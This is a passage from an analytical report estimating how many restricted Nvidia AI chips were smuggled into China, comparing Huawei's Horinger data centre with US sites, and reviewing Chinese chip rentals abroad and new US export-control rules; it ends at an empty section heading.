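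The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways, by adding up reports of chips that had gone missing from legal supply chains and by estimating how many chips dealers were selling inside China. The two totals should be about the same, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and then reach a buyer.

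### Chips missing from the supply chain

Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The allegations add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Because some allegations are more doubtful than others, Epoch AI used ranges for the number of chips that reached China. For Super Micro, the range was from half to all of the $2.5 billion of servers. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is a gap between two counts, it was from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips.

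| Case | Alleged chips | Alleged H100e | Middle of Epoch AI's range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 56,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 (no reduction) |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 | 192,000 |

Even the alleged H100e figures involve some guesswork. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and Epoch AI assumed that B200s made up half the chips in the Super Micro case. If they made up only a quarter, the same 80,000 chips would equal 110,000 H100e instead of 141,000.

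Epoch AI then reduced the total by about 20% to allow for inaccurate reports, and scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had noticed. Its central assumption was that journalists and authorities had detected about 25% of the trade. With the middle values from the table:

- 192,000 × 0.8 = 154,000 H100e in known cases
- 154,000 ÷ 0.25 = about 615,000 H100e in total

Epoch AI's own estimate is somewhat lower, with a median of about 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. It comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with random values for each uncertain input and shows the spread of results.

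### Whether the two largest cases overlap

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for 89% of the alleged H100e, so counting the same chips in both would distort the result. In April, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case, as different companies. It cited reports that Megaspeed bought its hardware from Nvidia and another supplier, Aivres.

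In the December 2026 indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice now alleges that some of the diverted servers were for Megaspeed and its customers. Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) reports that the indictment also accuses Megaspeed of helping to divert Nvidia hardware while presenting itself as an ordinary cloud company.

The same Chinese customers may therefore have received chips in both cases, but that doesn't mean Epoch AI counted any chip twice. Its Super Micro figure is based on what Company-1 bought, while its Megaspeed figure is the gap between Megaspeed's reported imports and Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites. A server that Company-1 bought and sent straight to a Megaspeed customer in China would be in the Super Micro figure only, unless Megaspeed's recorded imports also included it. Some overlap is possible, but the public evidence gives no reason to think it is large.

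The indictment also makes it more likely that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, which would raise the estimate. The table below shows the estimate for both possibilities at several detection rates.

| Share of smuggling detected | Middle values, no overlap | All of Megaspeed's missing chips counted twice | All of Megaspeed's missing chips separate and in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.54 million | 1.09 million | 1.98 million |
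| 25% | 615,000 | 435,000 | 790,000 |
| 50% | 307,000 | 218,000 | 395,000 |
| 80% | 192,000 | 136,000 | 247,000 |

A complete overlap would lower the total by 29%. The detection rate matters far more, since lowering it from 80% to 10% makes the total eight times larger.

Epoch AI based its 25% detection rate partly on the rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can use invoices and bank records to find earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but tax inspectors have far more experience with evasion than anyone has with chip smuggling.

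At a detection rate of 25%, about 460,000 H100e would have entered China undetected, more than four times the middle value for Super Micro. If so, more large cases from before 2026 should gradually emerge. The Earthmade arrest in October 2026 may be one of them. The $300 million of servers in that case would hold roughly 10,000 GPUs at about $31,000 per chip, the average in Epoch AI's Super Micro figures. It would take dozens of cases that size to account for the rest of the undetected chips.

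### Sales inside China

Dealers in China can sell restricted chips fairly openly, so reporters have been able to find and interview them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. One vendor told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

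From such reports, and following an earlier model, Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 dealers were active in 2024 and that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It used the geometric kind of range, in which the middle is as many times larger than the bottom as the top is larger than the middle. That gives about 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each. Epoch AI also assumed that 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and that companies arrange the rest for themselves:

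- 75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips sold by dealers in 2024
- 120,000 ÷ 0.82 = about 146,000 chips in total

The simulation gives a higher total than this because a few dealers sell very large numbers of chips, which raises the average above the median. For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to 20–200 dealers because fewer reporters had counted them. It also allowed for bigger sellers from April to July, when Nvidia's H20 was banned. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips in those months and that one dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth.

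This method gives a total of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its weakest part is the estimate of sales per dealer. If there were 38 dealers, each with sales at the bottom of the estimated range per dealer, the 2024 total would be under 8,000 chips. With 150 dealers at the top of that range, it would be 1.8 million. Dealers may also exaggerate their stock to attract customers, or sell to one another, which would count the same chips more than once.

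### Combining the two results

Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to the one based on missing chips because its cases have specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000. Despite the weighting, this is closer to the other simulation's median of 700,000 than to the missing-chips median of 530,000, because very high draws pull an average up more than low draws pull it down. For example, two draws of 400,000 and 1.6 million have a simple average of 1 million.

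Averaging the two methods also narrowed the range, raising the lower limit to 290,000 from 180,000 in one method and 230,000 in the other. This would be justified if the methods had independent errors, but they share some evidence. Five of the missing-chip cases also appear in the resale evidence, and both methods rely on reporters having judged the trade correctly. A total of 200,000 or 250,000 is therefore more plausible than the combined range implies.

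Epoch AI's figures imply that China had a little over 1.1 million H100e from lawful imports and its own factories. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the computing capacity inside the country at the low end of the smuggling estimate, and more than half at the high end.

### Other estimates

Epoch AI followed an earlier model from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulates two kinds of smuggler: shell companies that buy small quantities from resellers, and cloud companies that order large quantities from manufacturers and send some of the chips on to China.

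CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. From the listings that gave quantities, it calculated a total stock equal to about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers could advertise the same chips, and some might not have any until a customer pays, but chips already sold would no longer be listed. A Chinese start-up founder independently guessed in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s.

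*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates the total at 452,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 193,500 to 1.345 million. It adds CNAS's figure of 140,000 for 2024 to 312,000 for 2025 from its own simulation. The simulation gave 240,000 before the news of the Super Micro indictment, so that single case raised the 2025 figure by 30%.

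| Source | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Chips in both years | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | not covered | not covered | 103,000 H100e (2024 only) |
| ChinaTalk | taken from CNAS | 216,000 | 378,000 | 452,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 | 663,000 H100e |

The figures in the table are Epoch AI's reported simulation medians, so those for the two years don't add up exactly. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of their computing capacity is 47% higher, because it assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

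This agreement is only weak confirmation because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk used the CNAS result for 2024, Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model, and both added the Super Micro case. The CNAS and ChinaTalk analysts also gave Epoch AI feedback. A better test would use data that none of the estimates depend on.

### The Malaysian trade gap

Customs records are one source of such data. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record an export and China an import of about the same value. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compared the two sets of records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

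Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. An exporter breaking American law has a reason to give Malaysian officials a false description or destination. The Chinese importer has less reason to lie, because China does not ban the trade.

At $31,000 per chip, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 103,000 GPUs, or 22% of Epoch AI's total of 466,000. If the importers declared Chinese resale prices, which can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, the number would be between 50,000 and 70,000. Both figures are compatible with Epoch AI's estimate because smugglers also use other countries. The 50 diverted shipments that C4ADS traced were worth less than 0.5% of the missing $3.2 billion.

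TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese data showing that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than the $4.88 billion for all of 2024. That was enough for some to have been diverted to China, but Malaysia was also building many data centres, which could have used most of the chips.

The gap could also have lawful causes. China generally records imports by the country where the goods were made, while an exporting country records their last known destination. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, which resells it to a buyer in Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia makes a lot of servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn assembles them in the state of Johor, and that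 Super Micro's new plant there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month.

Most servers contain no restricted chips. If an ordinary rack of servers costs $100,000, 32,000 racks sold through Hong Kong would account for the whole $3.2 billion gap. Super Micro's plant could make that many in about six and a half months at full capacity, though it would be surprising if so much of its output went to China. Servers with H20s, which were legal until April 2025, could have taken the same route, and far fewer racks of them would add up to the same amount.

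Smaller differences arise because import values usually include freight and insurance, and two customs services may classify the same machine differently. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may also be missing from a country's export figures. Researchers could separate these causes from smuggling by checking whether Hong Kong recorded matching imports from Malaysia and whether the price per kilogram is typical of AI servers or of ordinary ones.

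### How much power the smuggled chips need

An H100 or H200 needs about 1.3 kW, including its share of the server, and a Blackwell chip about 1.8 kW. Using Epoch AI's yearly medians, and treating all the chips from 2024 and half of those from 2025 as H100s or H200s:

- 309,000 chips × 1.3 kW = 402 MW
- 140,000 chips × 1.8 kW = 252 MW
- total: 654 MW, or about 0.65 GW

All the smuggled chips together would therefore need less power than the computers at New Carlisle, which have an estimated 1,037 MW of IT power. At a PUE of 1.4, the data centres holding the smuggled chips would draw about 0.9 GW. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, almost 1.1 million chips, the IT power would be about 1.6 GW, less than New Carlisle is expected to have in 2028.

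The chips are also spread among many buyers. They would fill between 26 and 65 data centres of the traditional size, 10 to 25 MW each. Satellite images can reveal a gigawatt campus, but not which of China's many smaller data centres contain smuggled chips, so researchers can't check the estimate by looking for the electricity supply.

### Smuggling in 2026

No comparable estimate exists for 2026. Epoch AI thought in April that the flow of restricted chips might fall, because the United States had loosened its rules and broken up several large operations. But the looser rules did not necessarily bring more legal chips into China. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip, so buyers still had a reason to use the grey market.

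Customs officers have continued to find shipments. Malaysia seized 72 servers worth RM52.9 million (about $13 million) at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose headline gives the value in Singapore dollars. The exporter had declared them as "computer components" bound for another place in Asia. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported another case in October, in which the shipment was falsely declared as electric components.

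Together the two shipments were worth about $25 million, enough to buy about 800 chips at $31,000 each. If smuggling had continued at Epoch AI's rate for 2025, about 770 chips would have entered China every day. The seizures show that people were still trying to move AI servers secretly, but two seizures of this size are too small to show whether the trade grew or shrank.

Dealers were still advertising restricted chips in November. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that claimed to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong, and at least one said it had obtained them from Malaysia. If these offers are genuine, some of the chips that smugglers bring to Chinese dealers do not stay in China, so fewer are in use there than arrived.

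Researchers have also found signs that Chinese developers use Blackwell chips, as reported in Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). A model trained on smuggled chips in Shenzhen could show the same signs as one trained on rented chips in Malaysia, so this evidence cannot show how many Blackwells were smuggled.

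## Huawei's Horinger data centre and the chips Chinese firms rent abroad

Unlike the American sites, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, can easily get cheap electricity, but US export controls have left Huawei with too few chips, and the ones it has are weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries, which is generally lawful. American officials accuse at least one Chinese company, DeepSeek, of using smuggled chips in China.

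### Four buildings seen from above

Land clearing for the three zones of Huawei's campus began in October 2023. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to work out which buildings hold AI chips (*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, 2026). The three-storey buildings look almost the same in every zone, but those in the North zone have little cooling equipment and so probably hold ordinary servers. Four buildings in the other two zones have roofs crowded with cooling towers and chillers, enough to support 286 MW of IT power.

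Three of the four buildings appear to be running. One image shows what looks like condensed water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts" because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades have moved in between. Signs like these suggest that the first building was operating by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August. Epoch AI expects the fourth to open in late December.

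The 286 MW is what the cooling equipment could support with all four buildings full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity in operation at 170 MW, because it leaves out the fourth building and assumes that 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the surrounding district:

- 286 MW × 0.76 = 217 MW with all four buildings open
- 217 MW − 46 MW for the fourth building = about 170 MW

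Satellite images don't show the chips, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building holds the models Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, and the total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's estimate was 89,000 until early November, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

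The estimate implies that Horinger took 11% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold, which is plausible for one of Huawei's main sites. Cottier and Bye looked for larger AI data centres in China and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, one belonging to the data centre company VNET and the other to Huawei. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, and even the top of the estimate's interval would be only 13% of Colossus 2's capacity.

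### Computing per megawatt

Horinger also gets less computing from its electricity. The figures for the American site are from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*:

- Horinger: 81,000 H100e ÷ 170 MW = about 480 H100e per MW
- Colossus 2: 1,112,000 H100e ÷ 946 MW = about 1,180 H100e per MW

Colossus 2 therefore does about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt. Even the Trainium chips at New Carlisle deliver about 800 H100e per megawatt.

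To match Colossus 2 with Horinger's mix of chips, Huawei would need about 2,340 MW of IT power, 1,390 MW more than Colossus 2 has. At 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a subsidised price in parts of inland China, the extra electricity would cost about $680 million a year at full load. Colossus 2 cost an estimated $35.8 billion to build, or $7.2 billion a year over five years, so the extra electricity would add less than a tenth to a budget of that size.

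The chips would be much harder to find. Cheap power lets a country tolerate inefficient chips, but the country still needs enough of them. Matching Colossus 2 would take almost 1.5 million 910Cs, and Huawei had sold about 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

The gap in efficiency may widen. Epoch AI expects another building at Horinger to open in early 2028 with Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, adding 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e. The campus would then have about 400 H100e per megawatt, compared with a forecast of 1,190 for Colossus 2. The 950DT looks less efficient than the older 910C partly because Epoch AI rates the 910C by its 16-bit performance, as it does not natively support the 8-bit number format used for the comparison.

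### China's electricity advantage

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*. Much of it is wind and solar, which produce far less over a year than they would running constantly at full capacity. But even at an average output of 15% of capacity, one year's additions would supply about 81 GW, more than the average of 55 GW that all the world's data centres drew in 2025.

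The research firm BloombergNEF expects data centres to account for 6% of the growth in China's electricity demand between 2024 and 2030, compared with 38% in the United States. David Fishman, a Shanghai-based energy consultant, called connecting a new data centre to the grid "a non-issue in China". Developers in the United States may wait years for a connection, which is why xAI used trailer-mounted turbines for power.

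Elon Musk said in January 2026 that companies would soon be making more chips than they could switch on, except in China. He was right that Chinese developers can get power more easily, but they cannot freely buy the chips that American companies are struggling to power.

The Chinese government wants data centres near the country's wind and solar plants. Its "Eastern Data, Western Compute" programme, launched in 2022, encourages companies to build inland instead of in the crowded coastal provinces. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia (Ma, 2026, *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*). These regions have high curtailment, meaning that wind and solar plants often have to cut output that the grid cannot use. A national energy plan released in June 2026 treats computing as a way to use this surplus and promotes direct connections between data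 centres and clean power plants.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*, citing the Financial Times, reports that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia subsidise electricity for AI data centres that use domestic chips, halving the price to about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) reports that Alibaba, Tencent and other companies faced higher electricity costs after Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips that September.

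Chinese chips reportedly need 30 to 50% more power than Nvidia's H20 for the same work. With electricity at half price, their users would pay 65 to 75% of what an H20 user would pay for power without the discount, so the subsidy more than offsets the extra consumption. It would not quite offset the gap with the Blackwells in Colossus 2, because Horinger uses 2.5 times as much power per unit of computing.

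Cheap electricity has also encouraged local governments to build too much. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* describes how competition between them has left many data centres idle. Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest US cloud companies outspent China's top four on AI infrastructure by about eight to one, and suggests that one reason may be that the Chinese companies can also use state-backed data centres.

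### Why Huawei cannot make enough good chips

Huawei designs its chips but relies on other companies to make them, mainly SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Nvidia uses TSMC in Taiwan. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and costs more. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

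Defects are another difficulty. Manufacturers print many copies of a chip on one wafer of silicon and cut them into pieces called dies. The larger a die is, the more likely it is to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%, meaning that 70% of the dies work. With the same density of defects:

- a 400 mm² die would have a yield of 0.70^(400/137) = 35%
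- a 665 mm² die would have a yield of 0.70^(665/137) = 18%

The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 mm², and the new Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². Huawei probably made them smaller because it now depends much more on SMIC. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, which made them for a Chinese company that was secretly buying for Huawei. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the number at about 3 million dies, which together have the computing power of about a million H100s. That is more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the Nvidia chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

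In 2026 the tightest limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which consists of stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and let it read data very quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use these up this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity.

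Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with memory from several sources:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the chips would use Chinese HBM. Together they would provide about 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated 4% under the more generous assumption that Huawei would make two million chips. It expected Huawei's output to fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027.

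With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could produce about a million H100e in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. More memory would help, but Nvidia's chips are also improving. Epoch AI separates the two effects:

- in 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, a combined gap of about 200 times
- in 2028, it has 11 times as much HBM and gets 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, a combined gap of about 100 times

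Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

These comparisons cover only arithmetic, and Huawei does better on other measures. A model repeatedly reads its stored numbers from memory as it writes an answer, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic for inference. Huawei's 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second, half as much as Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI assumes that it also costs about half as much, $20,000 against $40,000, which would make the two chips equal in memory speed per dollar.

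Huawei also links more chips into a single system. Its current design has fast connections between 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and a version with up to 8,192 is due by the end of 2026. But data moves more slowly between distant parts of such a large system, so programmers have to keep most communication between nearby chips. Huawei's software for this is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

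### DeepSeek's planned data centre

DeepSeek reportedly plans to use Ascend chips for inference instead. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for a data centre it is building. The site, in Ulanqab, would eventually draw about a gigawatt, and its first part would open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

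At about half an H100e each, 160,000 chips would provide 80,000 H100e, almost exactly what Horinger has now. They would need about 290 MW of IT power if each used as much as Epoch AI expects per chip at Horinger, which fits the report that they would fill only part of the site.

The order would equal half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. According to 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026), it could take more than a year to fill, because a shortage of advanced memory limits production and Huawei has other customers to supply. DeepSeek can therefore probably get a gigawatt of electricity sooner than the chips to use it.

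### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can avoid both the shortage of Huawei's chips and the ban on Nvidia's best ones by sending its work to another country. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, where they planned to train a model to take home.

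At eight chips per server, the company had rented about 2,400 GPUs, the same number that the Houston smuggler Alan Hao Hsu ordered for Fortune Global. It needed only a rental contract and plane tickets, not false documents.

Larger companies rent more chips. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Those chips equal about 37,500 H100e, nearly half of Horinger's total, and need only about 27 MW of IT power.

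The Carnegie Endowment found that at least eleven organisations linked to the Chinese state had sought access to restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. It also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on five- to seven-year contracts.

Nobody knows the total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The top of the range is an estimate of all the capacity that anyone could rent:

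- American companies sold chips worth about 20 million H100e between 2022 and the end of 2025
- about 16 million remain after removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services
- about 11 million remain after removing what American AI labs use
- about 9 million remain after a closer look at the smaller buyers

Chinese companies could reach 9 million only by renting every available chip and leaving none for banks, universities or start-ups anywhere else. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it. The lower figure could be too low, because cloud companies do not publish this information and reporters will have missed some contracts, or too high for now, because some reported contracts are for unfinished data centres.

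King reports that ChinaTalk's analysts simulated the total and put it at about a million H100e. That would be more than a third of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use, including their own chips. Even King's lower figure is about as large as Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling, and more than eight times Horinger's capacity.

Rented chips are often better than those a Chinese company could buy. The United States allows sales of H200s to China with a licence, reportedly for no more than 75,000 chips per customer, and forbids sales of Blackwells. A Chinese company can rent either chip abroad, with no limit on the number. The cloud company also handles repairs.

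The disadvantage of renting is that someone else controls the hardware. A cloud company can close an account, and bills in Congress would let the US government restrict remote access to chips. A smuggled chip in Inner Mongolia would keep working whatever Congress decided, so a company that expects tighter rules may want some chips at home even if renting is cheaper.

### Reports of smuggled chips at DeepSeek

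In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing a model with smuggled Blackwell chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the alleged method. The buyers installed the chips in data centres in countries where the sale was legal. After inspectors approved the sites, workers took the equipment apart and shipped it to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called the scheme "farfetched", but said it follows up any tip it receives.

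This scheme would not have needed dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case, because the inspectors saw real chips. They could have discovered on a second visit that the chips were gone.

In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official made a similar accusation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Citizen Digital's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips, but would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

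DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not address the details but said Beijing opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and the expansive use of export controls, Deccan Herald reported.

The location is the most important part of the official's claim because DeepSeek could have lawfully rented Blackwells in Malaysia, whereas any in Inner Mongolia must have entered China without permission. The failed training run on Ascend chips also gives DeepSeek a clear motive to obtain Blackwells. However, both reports rely on unnamed people, who may have had the same information. No one has published a shipping record, photograph or serial number placing the chips at DeepSeek's site.

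Satellite images probably wouldn't settle the matter, because one training run doesn't need a very large site. A frontier run of 10^26 operations, spread over 100 days on chips working at 30% of their peak 8-bit rate, takes about 19,500 H100 equivalents. That is about 7,800 B200s, which would need 14 MW of IT power, no more than a traditional data centre uses. That computing capacity is about 3% of Epoch AI's central estimate for the amount smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

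## Licences, inspections and chips that report their location

BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, requires licences for exports of advanced chips and sends inspectors abroad to check that the chips are where the buyer said they would be. Since April 2025 the government has repeatedly changed which chips and destinations need a licence. Congress is now close to requiring companies to track chips after export. One tracking method would verify electronically that each chip is within a certain distance of a trusted computer.

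### Legal sales to China

Nvidia's H20 chip went back on sale in July 2025, three months after the Commerce Department blocked it. American officials argued that Chinese developers would keep using American technology if they could buy a weak Nvidia chip. Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of the revenue, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

In December 2025 President Trump offered similar terms for the H200, with a 25% share for the government. The H200 performs about 6.7 times as many operations a second as the H20. BIS set the conditions in January 2026. Officials review each application, an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips, and a manufacturer may ship to China no more than half the number it sells to American customers. This limit is meant to stop Chinese orders from taking chips that American companies want.

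Chinese customs officials reportedly turned H200s away that month, and Beijing later allowed only selected companies to buy them. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

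Since July 2025, anyone who exports or transships a high-performance American AI chip from Malaysia has needed a Malaysian permit and has had to give 30 days' notice. American export controls still apply to a chip abroad, but Malaysian customs officers previously had few grounds under local law to stop one from leaving for China. Smugglers won't apply for a permit, so the rule's main use is to give Malaysia grounds to seize falsely declared shipments.

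### Licences for five more countries

The largest change since April 2025 is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to be used for diversion. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that dated from the last days of the Biden administration and was never enforced by BIS.

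The rule exempts chips for companies headquartered in the United States or with an ultimate parent company there, provided the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for the licence that a Malaysian-owned competitor would need. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) points out that this could give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand.

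Under this rule, Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case, would probably have needed a licence for its servers. BIS could then have questioned the company before the servers left, instead of inspecting a warehouse afterwards. But prosecutors say Company-1's executives were willing to falsify records for Super Micro, and they could have sent BIS the same records.

Smugglers can also route orders and shipments through countries other than the five listed. C4ADS traced some diverted shipments through India, and Super Micro's co-founder allegedly wanted to place an order through Japan. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS warns that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

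### A limit on rented chips

The same rule restricts remote access, which American rules had generally permitted. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100:

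- 1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP per chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 760 chips

A cluster of that size needs about 1 MW of IT power and would take seven years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations at 30% of its peak rate. If the 300 servers that the engineers from Beijing rented in Malaysia used H100s, they held roughly three times as many chips as the limit. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan are about 50 times the limit.

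A Chinese company could try to rent 700 chips at each of 30 sites. That might work for inference, because each site can answer requests on its own. Training requires constant, fast communication between chips, so the sites would have to be linked, and the rule counts linked data centres as one.

The rule also applies to chips already abroad. A data centre that starts selling this much computing to Chinese companies after receiving its chips needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or face future export restrictions. BIS will review applications case by case, so the effect on the 670,000 or more H100e that Chinese companies may be renting depends on how many it approves.

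BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which videos a social media user sees. The exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can rank videos one day and train a language model the next. A data centre would have to know what its customers were running as well as who they were.

### Inspectors and the size of their task

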